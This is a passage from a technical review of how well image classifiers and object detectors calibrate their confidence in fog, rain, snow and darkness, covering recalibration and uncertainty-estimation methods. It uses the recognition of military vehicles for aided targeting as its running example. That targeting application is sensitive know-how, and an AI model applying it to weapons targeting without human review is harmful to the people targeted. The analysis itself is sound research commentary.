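| YOLO11m | 0% | 54% | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 50% | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
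| DETR | 3% | 63% | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

The detectors lost 19 to 35% of their mAP50 in rain and 16 to 24% in snow. The average loss was by far the largest at night, but it obscures large differences between classes. The night loss was 22 to 34% for cars, 35 to 49% for people, and more than 70% for buses and trucks. Buses and trucks together make up half of the average, although the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks.

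Fog left detection accuracy (mAP50) almost unchanged but raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.04 for Faster R-CNN and by 0.09 for DETR. This is possible because average precision depends only on the order of the confidence scores.

The rise may come from the smaller number of cars per image rather than from the fog. The clear test images contain about 11 cars each, and the ACDC images between four and five. If a detector draws the same number of false boxes on a quiet road as on a busy one, a larger share of its boxes will be false on the quiet road, whatever the weather. A rough estimate from Faster R-CNN's published precision and recall gives about ten false car boxes per image in clear weather, seven in fog, ten in rain, ten in snow and 13 at night. The number rose only at night, but the share of car boxes that were right fell from 48% in clear weather to 35% in fog and 18%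 at night.

For cars, much of the apparent harm from fog, rain and snow could come from emptier roads. The camera and country also differed between the clear and bad-weather images, so clear images from the same roads and camera would have made a fairer baseline. The cause matters to anyone who wants to know how fog itself affects a score. For an operator, it matters less than the result, since a detector trained where tanks are common will also be used in places where they are rare.

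DETR was already a poor detector in clear weather, with an mAP50 of 0.28 against 0.56 to 0.68 for the other models. Its very high ECE may therefore reflect this training run more than DETR's design.

### Can the YOLO scores be trusted at night?

The three YOLO models lost more than half of their mAP50 at night, yet their ECE was lower in every bad condition than in clear weather. Mahin and colleagues take the lower ECE as a sign that the models' confidence remains reliable, but there are two reasons to doubt that.

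The ECE leaves out missed objects, and YOLO11m missed more of them at night. It found 76% of the cars in the clear images and 60% at night. For people the figure fell from 55% to 36%, and for buses from 57% to 17%.

The other reason is that a detector can produce hundreds of boxes with very low scores per image. Nearly all of them are false, so a score near zero is close to perfectly calibrated. If these boxes are included, they can outweigh the few that an operator would see. In the following invented example, a detector looks for 1,000 vehicles by day and 1,000 by night. Each time, it also draws 20,000 boxes with a score of 0.01, of which 1% are right.

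| | Clear day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes with a score above 0.5 | 800 | 400 |
| Their average score | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Share of them that are right | 85% | 50% |
| Vehicles found by these boxes | 68% | 20% |
| ECE over these boxes only | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| ECE over all boxes | 0.002 | 0.006 |

At night, the scores that matter, those of the high-scoring boxes, are off by 0.30, but the overall ECE stays below 0.01. If these scores had still been off by only 0.05, the overall ECE would have halved at night because there were fewer such boxes, so a detector can appear better calibrated because it finds fewer objects.

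Readers cannot tell from the published figures whether this happened with the YOLO models. Mahin and colleagues do not state the minimum score for including a box, the number of bins, or whether the minimum was the same for all five detectors. Even the contrast between 0.02 for YOLO and 0.44 for DETR may therefore come partly from counting different kinds of boxes. The YOLO scores may also really be well calibrated. Recomputing the ECE separately for each condition, using only boxes above a realistic operating threshold, would settle the question. Kuzucu and colleagues showed that such a change in threshold can reverse the ranking of detectors.

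The low ECE shows that the average score over all the boxes counted was close to the share of boxes that were right, but a YOLO box with a score of 0.95 at night may still not have been right 95% of the time. In their survey of detection under distribution shift, Deshmukh and colleagues treat recall and ECE in the new conditions as separate requirements, both of which a detector has to meet.

### Counting the missed objects

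Huseljic, Herde and colleagues at the University of Kassel (2024) include missed objects in their evaluation, *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*. They treat each miss as if the detector had predicted "background" with a probability of 1, which makes it a fully confident mistake. They trained versions of DETR and Faster R-CNN on COCO and tested them on Open Images pictures of the same classes. The test pictures therefore differ from the training pictures in source and quality, but the study doesn't test the effect of weather. It also includes no one-stage detectors such as YOLO.

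On ten classes of traffic objects, the mAP fell from 0.49 to 0.38 for DETR and from 0.47 to 0.39 for Faster R-CNN. A variant of the ECE that squares the gaps before averaging them rose from 0.036 to 0.067 for DETR and from 0.057 to 0.135 for Faster R-CNN. The detectors' uncertainty about individual objects had almost the same distribution on both sets of pictures, so a user could not have told from it that the scores had become less reliable.

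On pictures of giraffes and elephants, both detectors became slightly more accurate after the shift, and their calibration stayed the same or improved. Huseljic and colleagues think this is because the new pictures each contained fewer animals, and the animals were about 50% larger. A shift can make a task easier, which may also explain why accuracy stayed nearly constant in ACDC's fog.

The Kassel results also depend on how calibration is measured. Huseljic and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on the shifted traffic pictures while keeping the weak and duplicate boxes it normally discards. The detector's calibration error fell from 0.065 to 0.056 when they looked only at the highest class probability, but rose from 0.030 to 0.046 when they looked at the probabilities of all the classes.

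DETR was better calibrated than the usual Faster R-CNN in Kassel but much worse calibrated in the test on ACDC. Differences in training and counting are enough to reverse the order, so architecture alone is a poor basis for choosing a detector with reliable scores.

### Where the studies agree

For classifiers, the result also depends on how calibration is measured. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) changed the brightness of 1,000 ImageNet photographs in steps, from 50% darker to 50% lighter. One measure of calibration depends only on how often each answer is correct given the model's probabilities. By that measure, a Vision Transformer was better calibrated than a ResNet at every brightness, and the error of both models hardly changed. By another measure, which also depends on how often each probability occurs, the better-calibrated model varied with brightness. The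 stable result is little evidence of how calibration changes in darkness, because a daylight photograph at half its brightness has none of the noise or glare of a real night.

Accuracy usually falls further than confidence when conditions worsen. Hekler and colleagues found this in all six of their networks on ImageNet, and Fauzan and Surya found it in four of their five vision-language models. A model whose scores are about right in clear air will therefore tend to be overconfident in bad conditions, while an underconfident model's accuracy can fall somewhat relative to its confidence before it becomes overconfident.

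The size of the change is much less certain. The heaviest benchmark fog added 0.22 to the ECE of a Vision Transformer on tiny CIFAR-100 pictures, while fog of the same nominal severity barely reduced the accuracy of vision-language models on larger photographs. On real roads, fog, rain and snow added between 0.03 and 0.11 to the ECE of Faster R-CNN and DETR, though some of that increase may be due to quieter streets. Detection worsened most at night, but Faster R-CNN had its highest ECE in rain.

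## Can confidence scores be corrected for conditions the model has not seen?

Developers can adjust a trained model's confidence scores without changing the network. They run the model on labelled images that it did not train on, compare its scores with how often it was right, and fit a rule that converts raw scores into better calibrated ones. This recalibration usually works well when later images resemble those used to fit the rule, but images taken in fog, snow or darkness often don't.

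### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax step. Suppose the logits for tank, truck and armoured carrier are 6, 2 and 1. T = 1 leaves them unchanged, and softmax gives the tank a score of 0.98. At T = 2 the logits become 3, 1 and 0.5, and the score falls to 0.82. A T below 1 would raise the score above 0.98. The classes keep their order, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change.

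Developers choose the T that gives the lowest average loss on the held-out images. The loss is usually the negative log-probability already used in training. Suppose 100 held-out images all have the logits above, and every vehicle that isn't a tank is a truck. If 98 are tanks, the average loss is 0.10 at T = 1 and 0.24 at T = 2, so it is better to leave the scores unchanged at T = 1. If only 80 are tanks, the loss is 0.82 at T = 1 and 0.60 at T = 2, so the higher temperature is better. The best T therefore depends on how often the model was right on the held-out images.

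Guo and colleagues concluded that temperature scaling was the simplest and fastest of the methods they compared, and often the most effective. However, with three or more classes, changing the temperature T can change how images rank by confidence. For example, an image with logits 2, 0 and 0 scores 0.79 at T = 1, above an image with logits 4, 3 and −10, which scores 0.73. At T = 2 the order reverses, with the first image scoring 0.58 and the second 0.62. An operator who checks only the least certain labels may therefore get a different set to check after the correction.

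### Isotonic regression

A single temperature can't fix a model that is overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it requires only that a higher raw score never receive a lower corrected score.

Suppose the held-out answers fall into four equal groups with raw scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and accuracies of 50%, 70%, 60% and 80%. The two middle groups are out of order because the one with the higher score is less accurate, so the method merges them and gives both their joint accuracy of 65%. The corrected scores are 0.50, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.80. With thousands of individual answers, the same procedure produces a stepped curve that can follow almost any pattern of error.

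This more flexible fit needs more labelled data than fitting a single number does, and it gives all answers on the same step the same score, which erases any difference between them. Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, list several variants that smooth the steps. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that the staircase can be unstable and may carry over poorly to confidence ranges that were rare in the held-out data.

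### Why a clear-weather correction fails in fog

The earlier calculation with tanks and trucks shows how the correct temperature T changes. Each image in that calculation gave one number x, which in clear air averaged +2 for tanks and −2 for trucks, with a spread of 1. The log-odds of a tank (the logarithm of its probability divided by the truck's) are then 4x. If fog leaves a share t of the contrast, and the spread stays at 1 because it comes from the camera, the averages shrink to +2t and −2t and the true log-odds become 4tx. The model still uses 4x, so the correct T is 1/t.

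The table applies this to tanks at three distances when visibility is 500 m.

| Distance | Contrast left | Correct T | Corrected value of a raw 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, in clear air | 100% | 1 | 0.95 |
| 50 m | 74% | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 250 m | 22% | 4.5 | 0.66 |
| 500 m | 5% | 20 | 0.54 |

A fit on clear images would choose T = 1 and leave all the foggy scores unchanged. A fit on a mixture of foggy images would choose an intermediate value, too high for the near tank and too low for the far one. The correction can even move the scores in the wrong direction. If the spread comes from differences between vehicles, fog shrinks it along with the signal, and the correct T at 250 m is 0.22 instead of 4.5. With real networks too, clear images contain no information about how far the model's accuracy will fall in fog.

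In tests on real networks, temperature scaling has both improved and worsened calibration on corrupted images. Zhang and colleagues applied it to DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network, after ordinary training. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.41 to 0.13 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, but rose from 0.26 to 0.36 on corrupted images from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For a version trained with focal loss, which already holds confidence down, the ECE on Tiny-ImageNet rose from 0.15 to 0.48. The likely reason is that these networks were underconfident on clean images, so fitting gave a T below 1, which raised scores that were already too high on the corrupted ones. Hekler and colleagues saw a milder form of this with EVA.

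A correction can fail even when the change in conditions has nothing to do with weather. Kuzucu and colleagues applied isotonic regression to Deformable DETR, an object detector trained on the COCO photographs. Fitting the correction on other COCO photographs reduced the detector's calibration error from 12.8% to 1.3%, but fitting it on Objects365, a different collection of everyday pictures, raised the error from 12.8% to 14.2%.

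### A separate correction for each kind of weather

The most direct remedy is to fit a separate correction for each condition, such as fog, snow or night. Developers then need labelled images of every condition, which for military vehicles means filming known vehicles in each kind of weather. The system also has to identify the current condition to apply the right correction. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports this problem with a related method that sets a separate operating threshold for each kind of weather. Its estimators used only the camera image and could not reliably identify fog.

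A weather station could supply the label instead, but "fog" would still not distinguish between the three foggy rows of the table above. A visibility reading and the distance to the target would be more useful than the label.

Unlabelled images from the new conditions are much easier to collect than labelled ones, because a drone can film a foggy road without anyone naming the vehicles on it. These images show how the scene has changed, but not how often the model is wrong. One way to use them is to refit the confidence correction on the labelled clear images, giving more weight to those that look most like the new ones. This helps only if some of the labelled images resemble the new ones, and in thick fog perhaps none will.

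### A separate correction for each image

Other methods choose a temperature for each image and need nothing from the new conditions. In June 2026, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed quantile-adaptive temperature scaling, which sets

T = a(1 − q) + b

q is the share of held-out images whose confidence was no higher than the new image's, and a and b are positive numbers fitted to the held-out images. If a = 2 and b = 1, T is 1.2 when q is 90% and 2.8 when q is 10%, so low scores fall the most.

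Chakraborty and colleagues fitted this and several other corrections on clean CIFAR-100 images and applied them unchanged to corrupted ones. The table gives the ECE of a Vision Transformer. HFE, an earlier method, is the only one that needs sample images from each new condition.

| Correction | Lightest fog | Heaviest fog | Heaviest snow | Heaviest shot noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
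| Temperature scaling | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| HFE | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Quantile-adaptive | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The new method clearly did best, even against HFE, but its error of 0.11 in heavy fog is still large, about the same as the model's uncorrected error on clean images. Isotonic regression more than halved the ECE on clean images, from 0.108 to 0.047, but oddly increased it in the lightest fog, which had barely changed the uncorrected model's ECE. This may be an example of the instability that Chakraborty and colleagues describe.

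They attribute their method's success to its use of rank, arguing that fog may change all the scores but mostly preserves their order. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the clean images fix the value of q for every score, so a score of 0.95 gets the same temperature in fog as in clear air. The method can respond to fog only if the fog has lowered the raw score, which probably happened often enough in this test to produce the large gains. A tank that the model confidently calls a truck in fog would get only the mild correction meant for confident answers in clear air.

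Making the formula more flexible did not help. When Chakraborty and colleagues replaced its straight line with one of ten segments, the ECE on clean images barely changed, but the average over all corruptions at the highest severity rose from 0.099 to 0.106. Adjusting the score for each image is also not enough by itself. AdaTS, another method in their comparison, averages the logits from several altered copies of each image, but its average ECE at the highest severity was 0.295, against 0.293 for ordinary temperature scaling.

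Gharoun and colleagues correct scores using the image's features as well as the raw score. Their method compares those features with the features of held-out images to sort the model's answers into probably right and probably wrong. It applies isotonic regression to the first group and pushes the scores of the second toward an even split between the classes, so two images with the same raw score can receive different corrections. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this produced fewer confident mistakes than ordinary isotonic regression. Those datasets contain no bad weather, and the comparison might also fail in thick fog, because a foggy image's features may not match those of any held-out image, or may match those of the wrong ones.

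### Changing how the network learns

Developers can also try to train a network whose confidence scores stay more reliable in unseen conditions. This needs no images from those conditions, but it requires retraining the network, so it is of little use to someone who has bought a finished system.

Zhang and colleagues first released frequency-aware gradient rectification in August 2025. They think networks become overconfident by relying on fine detail, so in each pass through the training data they remove fine detail from some of the images with a filter similar to JPEG compression. This encourages the network to use larger shapes, but it also makes it underconfident on clean images. With filtering alone, its ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images was 0.115.

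The second part of the method prevents this. At each training step, the program calculates two gradients, which are lists of numbers showing how each weight affects a loss. The first is for the main loss on all the images, and the second is for a measure of calibration error on the unfiltered ones. If the two conflict, the program removes the conflicting part of the first. For example, if the main gradient is (3, −1) and the calibration gradient is (0, 2), the main gradient becomes (3, 0). A small step in this direction leaves the calibration error on unfiltered images almost unchanged. In the same test, the full method had an ECE of 0.007.

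The table compares this training with ordinary training for DenseNet-121, with results averaged over 15 corruptions at five severities. The middle column shows results for dual focal loss, an existing loss that the new method also uses.

| Corrupted test set | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, dual focal loss only | ECE, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.235 | 0.162 | 0.090 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.412 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
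| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.258 | 0.131 | 0.124 |

The existing loss produced much of the improvement, and nearly all of it on two of the three datasets. The filter and the gradient correction made a large difference only on CIFAR-10. The averages don't show how well the method handles fog. Fog weakens large shapes as much as fine detail, so learning to rely on large shapes may help less in fog than against camera noise.

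Zhang and colleagues also tested real changes in conditions, but none involved weather. On tissue slides from a hospital not included in the training data, the ECE was 0.122 with ordinary training, 0.027 with dual focal loss and 0.024 with the full method. For a small Vision Transformer tested on the same slides, the full method lowered the ECE from 0.163 to 0.101, but its accuracy fell from 82% to 76%.

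Their comparison includes AugMix, a simpler method that trains the network on heavily altered copies of its images. On corrupted CIFAR-10, AugMix with temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.085 and an accuracy of 82%, both better than the new method's 0.090 and 75%. On the tissue slides, AugMix had an accuracy of only 71%, against 87% for ordinary training. Good results on artificially corrupted images are therefore weak evidence that a method will work in the field.

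Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data and found that its calibration was best at around the 60th. After that, accuracy improved only a little while the ECE rose. Their method keeps a frozen copy of the network from that early stage and adds two penalties to the training loss. One discourages the network's probabilities from moving away from those of the early copy. The other discourages high confidence on images that lie between two class averages of the early copy's features.

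On clean images, the ECE fell from 0.034 to 0.005 on CIFAR-10, from 0.092 to 0.013 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.055 to 0.014 on Tiny-ImageNet, with slightly higher accuracy on all three. When the researchers used a late copy instead of an early one, the ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.021, which supports their explanation. The evidence for changed conditions is weaker. Their charts for corrupted CIFAR images show a lower ECE than most rival methods at every severity, but don't separate fog or snow from other damage. Xie and colleagues also choose the early copy by its calibration on clean images, and the best stage for clean images may not be the best for foggy ones.

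The main weather evidence for all three recent methods comes from artificially corrupted CIFAR images, which are 32 pixels wide. None of these tests includes a vehicle photographed in real fog, and all of them use classifiers, which label the whole image and so can't miss an object as a detector can.

### What recalibration does for a detector in fog

Kuzucu and colleagues argue that several research groups relied on unfair comparisons when they reported that building calibration into a detector's training worked better than temperature scaling. These earlier studies usually measured calibration on boxes with scores above 0.30 but accuracy on the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image, so the two figures described different sets of boxes. The studies also put temperature scaling at a disadvantage by fitting it on a different dataset from the one they tested on. Some of their detectors were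 undertrained. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained Deformable DETR for four times as long on larger versions of the Cityscapes street scenes, its calibration error fell from 13.8% to 2.9% without any calibration method. Cal-DETR, the strongest of the detectors with calibration built into their training, had an error of 4.0% after the same training.

When fitted fairly, simple corrections did much better than specialised training. On COCO, Cal-DETR had a calibration error of 8.7%, while the ordinary detector had 1.3% with isotonic regression and 0.9% with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of each score by one fitted number and adds another.

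Zhang and Su accept this criticism but still see a use for calibration during training. Recalibration after training only rescales the detector's scores. If the rule for a correct detection is wrong, as they believe the IoU test is for tiny people in infrared images, the detector has already learned from bad labels, and rescaling can't undo that.

For their own tests, Kuzucu and colleagues use a localisation-aware calibration error. They sort each class's boxes into 25 bins by score, take the gap between the average score and the average IoU in each bin, and average the gaps over bins and then over classes. They also report the average gap between score and IoU for individual boxes, and a detection error that combines missed objects, false boxes and badly placed ones. If a detector finds six of ten vehicles with an average IoU of 0.8, misses four and draws two false boxes, its detection error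 is (4 + 2 + 6 × 0.2) / 12, or 60%.

Researchers fitted isotonic regression on clear street scenes and tested it on similar scenes and on Foggy Cityscapes, a set of such scenes with artificial fog added.

| Test images | Correction | Calibration error | Average gap per box | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | None | 20.3% | 26.0% | 57.2% |
| Clear | Isotonic regression | 9.0% | 23.7% | 56.8% |
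| Foggy | None | 18.5% | 22.3% | 69.4% |
| Foggy | Isotonic regression | 10.0% | 21.2% | 69.5% |

The correction reduced the calibration error in fog from 18.5% to 10.0%, even though it was derived only from clear images. The three specialised training methods had errors between 20.0% and 24.7% in fog, all higher than with no correction.

Judging by the table, the correction probably carried over because the uncorrected detector was no worse calibrated in fog than in clear air, so isotonic regression mostly repaired a fault present in both conditions. On Cityscapes images with a wider range of artificial damage, where the detection error was 80%, the correction reduced the calibration error only from 21.4% to 16.4%. When Kuzucu and colleagues tested a COCO detector on pictures from Objects365, the correction raised the calibration error slightly, from 16.4% to 17.2%.

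The correction reduced the average gap between a foggy box's score and its quality only slightly, from 22.3% to 21.2%. It brought the average score in a bin closer to the average quality of its boxes, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in those averages, so individual scores were still far off on average. Closing that gap would require scores that separate good boxes from bad ones more sharply, and a rule that only stretches or squeezes the existing scores can't produce them.

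The detection error stayed at about 69%, compared with 57% in clear air. Recalibration changes the confidence scores of the boxes, so it can't find a vehicle the detector missed or, as Gharoun and colleagues point out, turn a wrong answer into a right one. In the calculation for tanks and trucks, a perfect correction at 500 m would lower the average score to 0.54, because the model is right only 54% of the time. With an operating threshold of 0.7, most of those answers would disappear from the operator's screen. A lower threshold would bring them back, but nearly half would be wrong.

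## Can a model measure its own uncertainty?

Softmax scores do not show how much relevant training data supports an answer, and recalibration cannot add this information because it only adjusts scores the model has already computed. Several kinds of methods try to supply it by estimating model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty. Some compare the answers of many slightly different networks, some measure how far an image lies from the training data, and some train a network to output the amount of evidence for its answer.

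### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that share a design and a set of training images but start training from different random weights. Many different sets of weights fit the training images about equally well, so the networks learn somewhat different rules. Their predictions mostly agree on familiar images and can differ more on unfamiliar ones. An ensemble of M networks needs M times the training, memory and computing of one network. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) gives five as a common size, with diminishing returns beyond that.

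Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

With two classes it runs from 0 bits, when one class has all the probability, to 1 bit for an even split. For an ensemble, it divides into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of the members' entropies + disagreement

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members estimates data uncertainty, and the disagreement estimates model uncertainty. Disagreement is never negative, and it is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

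Suppose four members have to decide whether a vehicle is a tank or a truck.

| Each member's probability for "tank" | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

In the first row, the members all score the image as ambiguous, perhaps because the gun is out of sight. In the second row, the members give confident but conflicting scores, which suggests that the training images did not establish how to classify this kind of picture. The average score is 0.50 in both rows, so an operator who saw only the average could not tell the two cases apart.

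Real ensembles separate the two kinds of uncertainty less cleanly. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier benchmark in which estimates of data and model uncertainty had a rank correlation of at least 0.78. The researchers who ran it concluded that both estimates measured the same thing. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the true quantities may also be correlated, for instance if a model makes most of its avoidable mistakes on ambiguous images. In either case, displaying model uncertainty separately may add little information beyond the total.

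### Why fog can leave an ensemble united and wrong

If the vehicle in the third row is a tank, all four members make the same error. The ensemble outputs "truck" with a confidence of 0.95, and the disagreement is zero.

The members of an ensemble can make the same error because they share their training images, design and input image. They can all learn the same shortcut, such as treating a pale background as a sign of a truck, and fog then gives them all the same false cue. Averaging reduces the random errors that come from different starting weights, but it leaves an error common to every member unchanged, however many members there are.

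Statisticians call the error that varies between training runs "variance" and the error that all runs share "bias". Paplhám and colleagues describe an experiment by Jiménez and colleagues, who retrained models on many datasets from a known artificial process to measure both. The uncertainty estimates they tested captured only part of the variance and none of the bias.

Members of an ensemble sometimes disagree more on damaged images. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, found that a measure of disagreement in a deep ensemble rose from 0.037 on clean CIFAR-10 photographs to 0.176 on the most heavily corrupted ones. But the ensemble was right on only 57.5% of the corrupted images, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.206. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 0.78, so the disagreement had lowered its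 confidence, but by far too little to match its accuracy.

An ensemble of detectors also cannot measure its uncertainty about a vehicle that fog hides from every member, because none of them draws a box and the system has no predictions to compare.

### Dropout and Bayesian networks

Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on at run time and treats repeated passes over the same image as the members of an ensemble. The entropy formula then applies as before.

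Dropout requires no extra training, but each pass takes computing time. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) used 20 passes for dropout and three networks for the ensemble, so dropout needed almost seven times as many passes. The passes are also variations on one trained network, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that the passes' outputs tend to be too similar on images far from the training data. How much the outputs differ depends partly on the share of units switched off, which developers choose.

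A Bayesian neural network replaces the single value of each weight with a probability distribution. Its prediction for an image x, given the training data D, is an average over all possible sets of weights w:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Each set of weights counts toward the prediction in proportion to how plausible it is given the training data. Where relevant data are scarce, many different sets of weights remain plausible and their predictions diverge. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) found, as this theory predicts, that model uncertainty fell as the training set grew and rose on images unlike those in it, while data uncertainty stayed roughly constant.

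Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a large network. One common approximation, variational inference, learns an average and a spread for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters, and then draws random weights for each of several passes. Despite their stronger theory, these networks have usually done worse than ensembles. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute this to the approximation covering only one region of good weights, whereas separately trained networks end up in several. Lee and Kim, who worked partly with radar images of vehicles, add in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) that Bayesian networks can also be less accurate than ordinary ones.

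A version that takes less computation, the last-layer Laplace approximation, needs no retraining. It measures how sharply the loss rises when the last layer's weights change, and gives each weight a bell-shaped distribution, which is wider where the loss rises more slowly. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that its calibration rivals that of deep ensembles with almost no extra computation, but Gillis and Trappenberg rate its calibration as middling and its ability to flag unfamiliar images as no better than that of an ordinary softmax score. Their lower rating is probably the better guide to performance in fog, because the method ignores uncertainty in the weights of earlier layers. If those layers extract truck-like features from an image of a tank in fog, the last layer can label it a truck with high confidence.

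### Distance from the training data

Distance-aware networks need only one forward pass to estimate uncertainty. They compare an image's features with those of the training images and assign higher uncertainty when the two are far apart. This works only if unusual images get distinct features, and an ordinary network may give them the features of a familiar class instead.

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) limits how much each layer can distort distances, so that images far from the training data stay far from it in feature space. Its last layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. The network then shrinks the logits of distant images, which works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each image.

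Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) estimates model uncertainty and data uncertainty separately. After training, developers fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the features of each class. A new image whose features fall outside these distributions has high model uncertainty. The entropy of the softmax output estimates data uncertainty.

These methods could flag a foggy image that an ensemble would miss because all its networks make the same mistake, provided the fog has shifted the image's features away from those seen in training. Gillis and Trappenberg warn, though, that the estimates are sensitive to the network's design and training. They rate DDU and similar methods on par with ensembles at flagging unfamiliar images, but the benchmarks mostly use images of other kinds of object rather than bad weather.

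### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning also needs only one pass. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax step with one that produces an amount of evidence eₖ, zero or more, for each of the K classes. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Softmax gives a single set, such as 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. A Dirichlet distribution also describes how tightly the plausible sets cluster around their average. Its parameters and the resulting estimates are

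αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = Σₖ αₖ, pₖ = αₖ / S, u = K / S

where pₖ is the expected probability of class k and u is the uncertainty due to lack of evidence. The following amounts are invented.

| Evidence for tank, truck, carrier | S | Probability of "tank" | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57, 0, 0 | 60 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 19, 19, 19 | 60 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The second image is ambiguous but familiar, and the third is simply unknown. Softmax could give both the same three probabilities.

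The training loss penalises wrong probabilities, a widely spread Dirichlet distribution and evidence for the wrong classes. The last penalty grows over the first ten passes through the data, because at full strength from the start it could push the network to assign no evidence to any class. Sensoy and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and tested it on a "1" rotated by different angles. An ordinary softmax network confidently classified the rotated digit as a 2 or a 5, whereas the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees.

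Kaplan worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, which sponsored the study with the UK Ministry of Defence. The laboratory has since linked its wider research on uncertainty to aided target recognition, in which a person reviews the ATR result. In *U.S. Army AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making* (2021), an announcement carried by Defense Advancement, the Army researcher Maggie Wigness called better "machine confidence" a key component of improving automation. The aim was to train networks to report high confidence only when they are right, on a battlefield where computing power and communications are limited.

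A method that needs one pass and can report a lack of evidence suits that aim well. But the announcement doesn't name a method or give test results, so it is evidence that the Army is interested in the problem, not that it has decided to use evidential learning in ATR.

### Does evidential uncertainty shrink with more data?

Model uncertainty should fall as a network trains on more relevant images. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that many evidential methods do not behave this way. Their training losses push the network toward a fixed target,

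αₖ = 1 + ν · P(k | x)

where P(k | x) is the true probability of class k for the image x, and ν depends only on a penalty weight that the developers choose. Adding up the classes gives S = K + ν, so u = K / (K + ν). With three classes and ν = 57, u is 0.05 whether the training set holds a thousand images or a million. Sensoy and colleagues' original loss also has a fixed target, though without such a simple formula.

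Experiments by Shen and colleagues were consistent with the proof. As they enlarged the training set, accuracy rose but the estimated model uncertainty hardly changed. Changing the penalty weight also changed the estimate of data uncertainty, which should depend only on the images. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, likewise argue that such estimates are relative rather than absolute. An operator could at most use them to rank images within one system, because a u of 0.05 might mean something different in another.

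Some defenders of evidential learning accept this and make a weaker claim for it. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a study of how people click on search results, treats it as a heuristic that gives a reasonable proxy for uncertainty. Shen and colleagues themselves accept using it to flag unfamiliar images, because the formula holds only for the kinds of image in the training set and a network may well produce less evidence for other kinds.

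Others have changed the training. Tang, Jia and Du (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, note that the original penalty limits evidence only for the wrong classes, so evidence for the right class can grow too large. They derive a loss that limits it. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that a network cannot learn from a training image for which it produces no evidence. A few pictures of snow-covered tanks, added to fill a gap in the training set, might therefore have no effect.

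The most direct reply concedes the criticism. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, derive the same constant uncertainty and then replace ν with a quantity that depends on the data:

eₖ = n · d(x) · pₖ(x)

Here n is the number of training images, d(x) estimates how common images like x are among them, and pₖ(x) comes from an ordinary classifier. The product n · d(x) is roughly the number of training images similar to x. With three classes, u is 1 when that number is zero, 0.05 when it is 57, and 0.005 when it is 570.

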